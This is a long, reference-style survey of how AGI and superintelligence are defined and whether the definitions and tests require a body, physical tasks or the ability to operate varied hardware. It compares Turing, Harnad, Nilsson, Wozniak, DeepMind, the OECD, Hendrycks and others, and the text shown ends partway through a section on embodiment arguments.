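# What counts as artificial general intelligence: tasks, bodies and hardware

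## What do AGI, superintelligence and embodiment mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds people across nearly all the tasks that count. Neither definition specifies which tasks count. Almost everyone includes drafting a contract, proving a theorem and answering a customer's email. Researchers disagree about whether to include cooking in a stranger's kitchen, driving a van or learning to work an unfamiliar crane, all of which need a body or a machine that moves.

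Suppose a company builds a system that matches professionals at all desk work, including accounting, programming and legal research. The system reads, writes, talks and uses a computer, but it has never controlled a robot. Two people who agree on every fact about this desk system can still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

### Breadth and level of performance

A narrow AI system does one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, played only chess. A general system can do, or learn to do, a wide range of things, but not necessarily well. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference between generality and skill with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it outdoes everyone at arithmetic and is useless for anything else. The first large language models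 (programs trained to predict the next word in a text) were general but weak. They would attempt almost any typed request, but they were barely articulate.

A group at Google DeepMind turned this distinction into a grid. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, put generality in two columns, narrow and general, and performance in rows. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose competes only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a row in the general column, a system must reach that standard on most cognitive tasks, which means that a few brilliant results cannot lift a patchy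 system. In 2023 the group placed the chess engine Stockfish in the superhuman narrow cell and ChatGPT in the lowest general row for AI, "emerging". ASI was their name for the cell that is both superhuman and general, and it was empty. (Their grid lists calculator software under "No AI", so the calculator illustrates the two dimensions without being an entry in the superhuman row.)

The grid may need more than two columns to describe generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks for AI agents, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid makes generality an either-or property. They propose five levels, where the fourth is mastery of most domains of human cognitive work and the fifth is mastery of all of them. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, has long held a similar view that every real system has limits, though some are more general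 than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists in machines or people, because different problems call for different abilities, some of which are in tension with each other.

Measuring breadth by degrees still requires a list of tasks. On a list of cognitive tasks, the desk system scores close to the maximum. Adding plumbing, nursing and bricklaying to the list lowers its score, although the system hasn't changed. Morris and colleagues count only non-physical tasks in their general column, so they would classify it as at least a competent AGI.

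The desk system does not qualify as ASI, because it equals professionals but does not far exceed them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk of AGI mean either superintelligence or consciousness. Embodiment is also separate from superintelligence. A robot body would let the desk system do more kinds of tasks without making it superhuman at any of them, and the system could become superhuman at desk work without having a body.

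### Where the terms came from

The idea behind ASI is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". His definition does not include physical skill, but he wanted the machine's artificial neural network to be well connected to a "sensorium and motorium" (input and output) so that it could learn from reward and correction much as a child does.

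The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He wrote of replacing human *brains* in these jobs, which leaves it a little unclear who or what would do the physical work, though a replacement for a pilot's brain would be of little use unless it could work the controls.

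Goertzel and Shane Legg came to the phrase independently of Gubrud. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years after he had started using the term. He had rejected "strong AI" partly because it implied that everyone else's systems were "weak", and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it in a different sense, to do with whether a programmed computer really has a mind. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, date the term's popularisation to 2001 and say that Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people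 can typically do, a definition that doesn't mention Gubrud's mines and airplanes.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the change. She describes AGI as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue that aimed to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a slight on everyone else's research. Machines continued to struggle with handling objects, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions of AGI lost their connection to the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That last definition describes the desk system fairly well.

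If Mitchell is right, people dropped physical tasks because robots were bad at them, which is a poor reason to think the tasks never mattered. But her account probably does not cover the whole history. Good had limited his definition to intellectual activities decades earlier, before robotics had a track record that could have led him to exclude physical tasks.

### What counts as a body

"Embodiment" is a looser term than AGI or ASI. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorted the literature into six notions. Under the most permissive, a system is embodied if it and its surroundings can each disturb the other. This includes software, and even a granite outcrop in Antarctica, since the wind buffets the rock and the rock deflects the wind. Requiring a physical body excludes software but still includes chairs and tables. Stricter writers require sensors and motors, or a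 body with roughly the form of an organism, and the strictest require a living body, one that produces and maintains itself. The other two notions concern a system's social life and its history of interaction with its environment. So a person who says that intelligence needs a body could mean something that a chatbot already has, or something that no robot on the market could offer.

Most writers on AI now mean sensors and motors. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), for instance, defines an embodied agent as one with a physical body that enables both sensing and motor control. Under that heading it helps to keep three situations apart:

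- A system with physical embodiment controls real hardware, such as a robot arm with a camera, and has to cope with friction, delay and breakage.
- In simulated embodiment, the system controls a body inside a physics program. The body can fall over or drop things, but nothing breaks and the researchers can restart the scene.
- A system with tools alone searches the web, edits files or runs code. It acts and sees results, and it has no body at all.

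In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world and call a system that works only with data a digital agent. They also describe a middle position, which they associate with Yann LeCun, that a body in a simulation could be enough to produce intelligence. They argue that the computer a program runs on is not part of the agent, and so doesn't count as its body, because the program's behaviour depends on its internal logic.

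The same system can have only tools in one setup and a body in another. A program that sends commands to a robot arm and receives its camera images is controlling a body, even if it would consult a calendar through the same kind of software connection. The desk system has tools but no physical body. Its description leaves open whether it had a simulated body during part of its training.

Tools also matter for grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Many people say AGI needs a body because they think words have no meaning without one. Ma and Narayanan reply that a digital agent can ground its symbols without a body, by acting in a consistent environment and observing the effects.

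### Four claims about bodies

People who say that a general intelligence needs a body may be making any of four claims. The labels for these claims are this reference's own.

| Claim | What it asserts | What follows for the desk system |
|---|---|---|
| Learning claim | No system can become generally intelligent without a body. | Either a body played some part in its training, or its intelligence is not truly general. |
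| Task claim | Physical tasks are among those a general intelligence must be able to do. | It is an AGI only if it could also do physical work once someone gave it a robot. |
| Hardware claim | A general intelligence must be able to operate, or learn to operate, any body or machine that a human can. | Success with one robot would not be enough. It would also have to manage a car, a crane and an arm it had never met. |
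| Evidence claim | Only success in the physical world would be convincing proof of general intelligence. | It may be an AGI, but nobody yet has good enough reason to believe so. |

The learning claim is about causes, and evidence could in principle refute it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for generally intelligent agents, partly because humans and other animals, the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, all have bodies. The desk system looks like a counterexample, but the paper distinguishes "actual" general intelligence from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, and a defender could classify the desk system as simulated. That defender would then need to explain what evidence would count against the claim, if professional work in every office trade does not.

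A stronger thesis is that a body is part of intelligence itself, not only a means of acquiring it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes this thesis for biological bodies, with their physical limits and metabolic demands, and rates embodiment as more contested than other proposed requirements such as causal reasoning.

The task claim is about the scope of the word "general", so no discovery about how machines learn could settle it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) rejects the claim outright and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, in order to measure the mind and not the quality of its actuators or sensors. Someone who accepts the task claim still can't conclude that the desk system is unable to control a robot just because it has never done so. If the system folded laundry competently within an hour of being connected to a pair of arms, it would have had the ability,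 or at least the capacity to learn, all along.

The closest match to the hardware claim in the recent literature is a separate term, "Physical AGI". *Physical AI* (2026) sets this as its long-term goal and requires such a system to act effectively across tasks, environments and embodiments, and to gain new competence without a redesign for each task. Setting that goal for physical AGI does not commit anyone to requiring it of AGI in general. The hardware claim also does not follow from the modest point in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) that our notion of intelligence should not be tied to one particular embodiment. That principle would let a system with an unusual body, or none, count as intelligent, while the hardware claim would exclude a system that could use only one body.

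The evidence claim is about what observers are justified in believing. Mitchell worries that a machine with a high score on a human exam may be unable to go out and do what a person with that score could do. That worry could lead someone to the evidence claim, but she does not conclude that only a robot would convince her, and someone who doubts exams could accept better tests on a screen.

Writers combine these claims in different ways. Morris and colleagues leave the learning claim open, allowing that a body may turn out to be necessary for learning some cognitive tasks, but they deny that AGI requires the ability to do physical tasks. Good's paper takes a similar position. Gubrud leans the other way, since he wanted systems that could pilot airplanes and did not mind whether they were modelled on the brain. Someone could just as coherently reject the learning, task and hardware claims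 and keep the evidence claim. That person would say that the desk system might well be an AGI, that it need not lift anything to be one, and that written tests are too easy to prepare for.

The task and hardware claims are the hardest pair to separate, because anything that can operate a car can, to some extent, drive. A system that satisfies the hardware claim therefore also satisfies a weak version of the task claim. But the two claims require different kinds of breadth. A household robot that cooks, cleans and mends clothes to a professional standard, but only in the one body its makers trained it on, could satisfy the task claim and would fail the hardware claim. A system that learned to operate every machine it encountered about as well as a human beginner, but never reached a professional standard in any physical trade, would satisfy the hardware claim and fail any version of the task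 claim that requires skilled work.

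## Which definitions and tests require a body?

Most published definitions of AGI exclude physical tasks or don't mention them, but several well-known tests include them. Hardly any require hardware generality, the ability to operate any body or machine that a human can. Whether a definition covers physical tasks usually depends on two or three words, such as "cognitive tasks" or "economically valuable work". The choice between a machine with a body and one without goes back to Alan Turing.

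### Turing's brain without a body

In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing considered building an artificial man by replacing each part of a real one with machinery. It would have had cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands as well as an electronic brain, and would have learned by roaming the countryside, at some danger to the public. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts on his website that Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine but dismissed it as too slow and impractical. Turing proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain "more or less without a body".

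In 1948, Turing suggested five fields for a brain without a body: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. According to Brooks, games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of AI research in its first decade. Turing wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive of the five, but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. He left the body out because it was impractical, and he expected the machine to learn less without it.

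His 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", gave a different reason. In its imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is the machine and which is the person. Turing liked the game because it drew "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. The players could boast about their strength, but the interrogator could not demand a demonstration. A machine that could describe how to change a tyre, but not change one, could therefore still pass, and the desk system could enter the game as it is.

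At the end of the paper, Turing recommended trying two approaches to teaching a machine. One was to start with something abstract, such as chess, and the other was to give it the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English. His test conflicts with the task claim (that physical tasks are among those a general intelligence must be able to do) but leaves the learning claim open.

### Tests that need a robot

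Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests before proposing their own. They point out that language models already pass some versions of Turing's test, and that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Researchers had long been looking for harder tests, and some of those tests involve a machine with a body.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that typed conversation covered too little of what people do. In his Total Turing Test, which he proposed around 1990, a machine must also be indistinguishable from a person in how it deals with objects and people in the physical world. It has to recognise a cup and pick it up as well as talk about cups. It does not need a humanlike brain, because performance still decides the result. Since people can learn to drive or work a crane, a machine that passed the full test could do those things too, using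 its hands on the controls without being connected directly to the crane's motors.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI at Stanford, proposed an employment test that measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test doesn't explicitly require a body, but a full score does, because any country's workforce includes roofers, nurses and cooks. The desk system might do a large fraction of the jobs on its first day and then never raise its score. Nilsson favoured general systems that could learn jobs from instruction and experience, much as new employees do, and didn't want engineers to raise the score by building a separate machine for each job.

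Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, set a smaller task, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee maker, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which button to press. Most adults could do this in a few minutes. The machine needs to be a mobile robot with at least one good hand, and it has to work an appliance it has never seen. This requires a little hardware generality, but the robot has to master only one body because it presses the button with its own finger.

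In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included a harder version, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, among five tasks for judging AGI. The other four were understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues observe that only the cooking task requires a robot. Marcus defines AGI as flexible and general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. This definition doesn't require a robot, so someone could accept it and still reject the cooking test.

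Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes as the other students do and earn a degree. Most of the difficulty is in the studying, and a program taking the same course online would face nearly all of it. The amount of physical work depends on the subject, since a chemistry degree involves far more handling of equipment than a philosophy degree.

No empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which lists the Wozniak, Nilsson and robot student tests in a comparison prompted by claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. The review also includes a later list of ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Cooking is not on that list, so Marcus evidently came to think that he could test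 for general intelligence, or at least make a useful bet on it, without a cooking task.

### Definitions that don't mention a body

Some definitions don't list tasks, so readers have to work out whether physical ones count. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, wrote in 2015 of AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". It's natural to read this as including physical work such as plumbing, though it could also mean an equally broad range of different tasks. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, doesn't mention a body either. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI given $100,000 could make $1 million within several months. An AI could do that entirely from a computer, if necessary by hiring people for any physical work.

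OpenAI's 2018 charter has had more influence than any of these. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That work includes physical work, but a system only has to outperform humans at most of the total. A system with no body could therefore meet the definition if desk work made up 60% of the total, but not if it made up only 40%. The charter doesn't specify whether to measure the total in jobs, hours or wages, and these could give different answers.

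Morris and colleagues thought the definition in OpenAI's charter probably doesn't imply robotics, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is weak evidence about a text written three years earlier, since a company can close a division because of slow progress or a lack of money without changing how it defines AGI. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, has described taking physical work out of the definition as a concession, which suggests that at least some people there originally included it.

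### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, the source of the grid with narrow and general columns, rests on six principles that Morris and colleagues drew from the definitions they reviewed:

1. Judge capabilities and ignore the process behind them. An AGI doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious, and by the same reasoning it makes no difference whether it learned with a body.
2. Require both generality and performance, the two dimensions of the grid.
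3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help.
4. Judge potential and not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if law, safety or public opinion prevents anyone from employing it.
5. Test with tasks that people value in real life, even when these are hard to score automatically.
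6. Describe a path with several levels, and don't look for a single finish line.

In their third principle, Morris and colleagues say that physical ability "increases a system's generality" but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They leave open whether learning requires a body, so an AGI might still need one during training to perform well at non-physical tasks.

But their grid has no place to record the extra generality. The general column covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks", so if the desk system learned plumbing, it would become more general by the third principle but stay in the same cell. The fifth principle is also in tension with the third, because people highly value physical tasks such as repairing a roof and lifting a patient out of bed. Another column for physical tasks would solve both problems. Without one, each cell is best read as a minimum that doesn't show what else the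 system can do.

Morris and colleagues use the grid's five levels, from emerging to superhuman, to treat many disagreements about AGI as disagreements about performance. They match the definitions of Shane Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman to the competent level (the 50th percentile of skilled adults) and the definition in OpenAI's charter to the exceptional level (the 99th percentile). But placing Shanahan's and OpenAI's definitions in the general column assumes that both are about non-physical tasks, and neither definition's wording establishes that.

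### The OECD's two robot scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The indicators rate AI on nine five-level scales rather than defining AGI. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence.

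On the manipulation scale, a level 1 robot moves cereal boxes from locations someone has taught it. Typical tasks at levels 2 to 4 are picking up toy blocks, setting a table and unloading a dishwasher. A level 5 robot matches human ability in any environment and can help a person get dressed. The robotic intelligence scale measures how independently a robot acts, taking into account how complex and uncertain its surroundings are and how vaguely its task is specified. Its top level includes robots that assist disabled people at home and cars that drive well in varied, changing conditions.

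The OECD placed the best systems of the time at about level 2 on its scales for manipulation and robotic intelligence. The manipulation assessment drew on 11 benchmark tasks, and no benchmark covered the top two levels comprehensively. There were so few benchmarks for robotic intelligence that the assessors combined a literature review with workshops and interviews.

Embodiment also counts on the social interaction scale, as one of three dimensions of the social setting. ChatGPT 4o reached level 2, with a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. Sony's robot dog AIBO also reached level 2. It has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. Attracting a waiter's attention is one of the examples at level 4.

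A system would need a body to reach level 5 on all nine scales, but one body could be enough. The manipulation scale covers how well a robot generalises across movements, objects, environments and constraints such as time limits, and the top level of the robotic intelligence scale requires a wide range of tasks and environments. Neither scale gives credit for transferring skills from one robot to another. The desk system would rate high on most scales and lower on social interaction, and it would have no demonstrated ability on the two robot scales. Someone would still have to decide which ratings matter for calling it an AGI.

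### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on test results. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities underneath.

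There are ten areas, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. The paper divides each area's points among narrower skills. Reasoning, for instance, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding other people's mental states, and one each for planning and adaptation. The total is the "AGI Score", and a score of 100% means AGI.

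GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. None of the 43 points it missed required a body. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores now mainly illustrate the method.

The underlying theory does include bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the theory's 16 broad abilities in a table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. They include smell, touch, kinesthetic abilities (awareness of one's own position and movement), psychomotor abilities and psychomotor speed. According to the paper, Hendrycks and his colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities, but only these five are plainly bodily. The nearest candidate for a sixth is decision speed and reaction time, although *A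 Definition of AGI* tests reaction time in its speed category.

A few tasks in the test still relate to having a body. One of the ten speed points is for drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A visual reasoning question asks which trajectories a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, and another task asks whether the events in a video are physically possible. These tasks measure cursor control and knowledge of the physical world, but they don't show whether a system could physically close the suitcase.

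The paper justifies these omissions on the grounds that it measures the mind and not the hardware. This is a better reason to leave out grip strength than to leave out touch. Recognising a key in your pocket by feel takes perception and judgement, just as recognising it by sight does, yet the test awards 20 points for vision and hearing and none for touch.

Other researchers have used CHC theory to reach nearly the opposite weighting. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) both rate the generality of computational models of human thought with the formula

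G = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × S

where C is the average score for quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and S is the score for sensorimotor ability. Both papers justify the split by the importance of embodiment in human cognition. They set out to assess how well models resemble human thinking, so neither offers the formula as a definition of AGI. But it shows how much depends on the weights. A desk system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 50%. It would get 100% from Hendrycks and his co-authors, and if they had added the five bodily abilities as extra areas of equal weight, it would get 67%.

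Psychological theory doesn't determine which of these numbers to use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the CHC approach with taking its list of abilities from a source that AI researchers can't revise to suit themselves, but notes that test designers still choose the weights, how to treat different senses and how to add up the scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a total can be misleading, since a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Those scores don't cover physical work, so a reader who cares about it would need an eleventh.

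### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose position on bodies is less clear. Legg and Morris, who worked on the 2023 levels, are among its authors. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

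Generation means producing outputs, including text, speech and actions. The framework lists "motor control" under actions, alongside computer control and tool use, and defines it as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators. Burnell and colleagues write that a generally intelligent system "should be expected to exhibit" the abilities on their lists. Read literally, this means that DeepMind's 2026 account of AGI requires some motor control, which its 2023 account did not.

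The rest of the framework makes that reading less certain. Burnell and colleagues call it a starting point and expect that some parts of human cognition won't be relevant to artificial systems. They say a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They do not describe touch, smell and temperature in detail because, although these senses could help with cooking or manufacturing, their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

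The scoring could also make motor control irrelevant in practice, because motor control is only one ability within generation. For each faculty, evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score is the percentage of those people it outperforms. A system that wrote and spoke superbly but couldn't move a gripper might still beat the median adult at generation as a whole if the evaluators averaged its results. Burnell and colleagues say there are many ways to combine the results, and they don't settle on one. If the evaluators required a pass in every listed ability, this system would also have to control a robot.

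The 2023 levels compare a system with skilled adults, while the new framework compares it with ordinary ones. This change lowers the standard in law or programming, where most people have little skill. It would not lower it much for physical tests such as tying a shoelace or carrying a full cup across a room, because nearly all able-bodied adults do these things well.

*A Definition of AGI* and the DeepMind framework also differ on what such a test would measure. Burnell and colleagues separate the quality of an output from the decision to produce it, and say that generation is about execution. A robot's execution depends partly on its motors and joints, which Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to keep out of their score. DeepMind's group prefers to evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, and accepts the awkward result that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its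 harness, the software that connects it to the test. If the desk system has no robot, the evaluators have to decide whether to provide one.

*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the framework, launched a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to create the framework's tests, which had not yet been built. The paper gives metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, but not motor control, as examples of areas with large gaps in the available tests.

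### Physical AGI

One recent definition requires physical action. *Physical AI*, a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory dated October 2026, defines physical AI as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. Physical AGI is the general form, which must be effective across tasks, environments and embodiments. The monograph's chapter on physical AGI covers generalisation in open-world settings, social intelligence, teams of agents and systems that continue to develop on their own, so the goal is much broader than skill with many robots.

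The phrase "across embodiments" comes closer to hardware generality than anything in the other definitions, but it doesn't specify a range of bodies. Hardware generality covers the hardware that people can learn to operate. A controller that worked well in two robot arms, a four-legged robot and a humanoid would be competent across embodiments, but it might still be unable to learn to operate an excavator. The phrase could also include bodies that no human could control, such as a swarm of small drones.

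### What superintelligence has to be good at

Definitions of ASI agree about bodies more than definitions of AGI do. The best known comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The words "cognitive performance" limit the comparison to thinking, even if the domains include surgery and carpentry, so a superintelligence might plan an operation better than any surgeon without being able to hold a scalpel.

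DeepMind's top level covers only non-physical tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also refers to cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" of them until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The campaigners had a practical reason not to mention bodies, because a ban limited to systems with robots would miss the data centres where companies train their models.

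The three wordings differ on performance. A system that narrowly beat every living person at 60% of cognitive tasks, and was only good at the rest, would meet DeepMind's standard, which applies to most tasks and sets no minimum margin. It would fail Bostrom's, which requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, and it would fail the Statement's for much the same reasons.

*A Definition of AGI* adopts Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and covers physical work under a separate term, "Replacement AI", which means AI that performs almost all tasks more effectively and cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Under these definitions, a superintelligence could exist for years while people still laid bricks for a living, if robots stayed clumsy or expensive.

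### The definitions side by side

"Partly" in the third column means that a system would have to operate some unfamiliar machines or more than one body, but not everything a human can operate.

| Definition or test | Physical tasks required? | Hardware generality required? | Level of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game (1950) | No | No | Hard to tell from a person in typed conversation |
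| Harnad's Total Turing Test | Yes | Partly: people can learn to operate many machines by hand | Indistinguishable from a person in conversation and action |
| Nilsson's employment test | Yes, for a full score | Partly: some jobs consist of operating machines | Acceptable work, measured by the fraction of jobs |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Yes | Partly: an unfamiliar coffee maker | A drinkable cup of coffee |
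| Goertzel's robot student | Yes, to a degree that depends on the subject | No | Good enough to graduate |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Depends on how much valuable work is physical | Not stated | Better than humans at most such work |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | No, though they add generality | No | 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Level 5 on every scale, OECD | Yes | No | Human level, including manipulation |
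| *A Definition of AGI* | No | No | A well-educated adult in all ten areas |
| Ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues | Unclear: motor control is on the list but may not affect the result | No | A profile against ordinary adults, with no fixed pass mark for AGI |
| Physical AGI, *Physical AI* | Yes | Partly: across embodiments | Effective action across tasks and environments |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | No | Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains |
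| DeepMind's ASI level | No | No | Better than every human on most cognitive tasks |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | No | No | Significantly better than all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |

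## Does a system need a body to become intelligent?

Even if a definition of AGI covers only desk work, a system might need a body to meet it. Turing had a similar worry about learning languages, and the learning claim extends it to general intelligence as a whole.

The strong claim is that a system without a body could never become generally intelligent. A weaker claim is that it could, but only with more data and computing power than anyone is likely to have. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, so a model might get what it needs from those people's physical experience without having a body itself.

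### Know-how, perception and meaning

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, based his argument on human skills. People know how to ride a bicycle or how far to stand from a stranger, but they can't fully state this knowledge as rules. Dreyfus thought that they weren't following such rules unconsciously either, but that practice had trained their bodies to respond to situations. He argued that a program built from facts and rules would lack this know-how and the common sense that depends on it.

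Dreyfus's main target was software that programmers wrote by hand. Language models learn patterns from examples without anyone stating the rules, so part of his criticism doesn't apply to them. His objection that some knowledge never gets into text still applies. Ma and Narayanan treat this as an objection about bandwidth. They answer that digital recordings can capture a continuous signal, that human senses also have limited resolution, and that images and sound can supply some of what text lacks. These replies address the amount of information, but even a perfect film of a cyclist doesn't contain what the rider feels when she leans too far and corrects herself. A follower of Dreyfus would say that people learn to ride through that feeling.

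Brooks came to a similar view by building robots. Earlier robots built an internal model of the scene, used it to plan, and then moved. In his robots, sensations triggered actions directly, because "the world is its own best model". The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *Embodiment* (2008), quotes two reasons that Brooks gave in 1991 for working with robots. One is that only an embodied agent "is fully validated as one that can deal with the real world". This is a version of the evidence claim, and someone could accept it without thinking that a body helps with learning. The other is that physical contact with the world gives internal processing a place to "bottom out", and so gives it meaning. This reason does support the learning claim. According to Wang, the approach succeeded in robotics but still had difficulty with learning skills and handling complicated goals. It had not shown that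 designers could build the rest of intelligence from perception and action.

Harnad explained in 1990 why symbols might not be able to get their meaning from other symbols alone. If you tried to learn Chinese as your first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, each definition would lead only to more words, and you would never learn what any of them refers to. This is the symbol grounding problem. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) sets out the argument, some symbols must get their meaning from a relation to the world, because otherwise a system's symbols, like the words in a book, get their meaning only from the people who use it.

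*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution. The system starts with iconic representations, analogue copies of what objects project onto its senses, which let it tell how much two things differ. It reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only the features that identify a kind of thing. The names of those categories are its elementary symbols, which it can combine to build all its other symbols. Once it has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from a description.

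To ground symbols as Harnad proposed, a system needs senses but doesn't obviously need limbs. A camera on a shelf could supply iconic representations of horses. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, Harnad's problem originally applied only to symbolic AI, and he hoped to solve it by adding neural networks. Ma and Narayanan report that the most common view is still that text-only models lack grounding, but that Coelho Mollo and Millière think such models can derive meanings that reach beyond language.

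### Every known example has a body

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for intelligence but perhaps not sufficient. It points out that humans and other animals all have bodies. It also appeals to evolution, because octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees behave in complex ways and the paper sees a clear continuity between their behaviour and ours. The paper suggests that a body might help because an agent that explores a complex environment, changes it and is changed by it receives meaningful rewards and punishments and learns to behave flexibly when conditions change.

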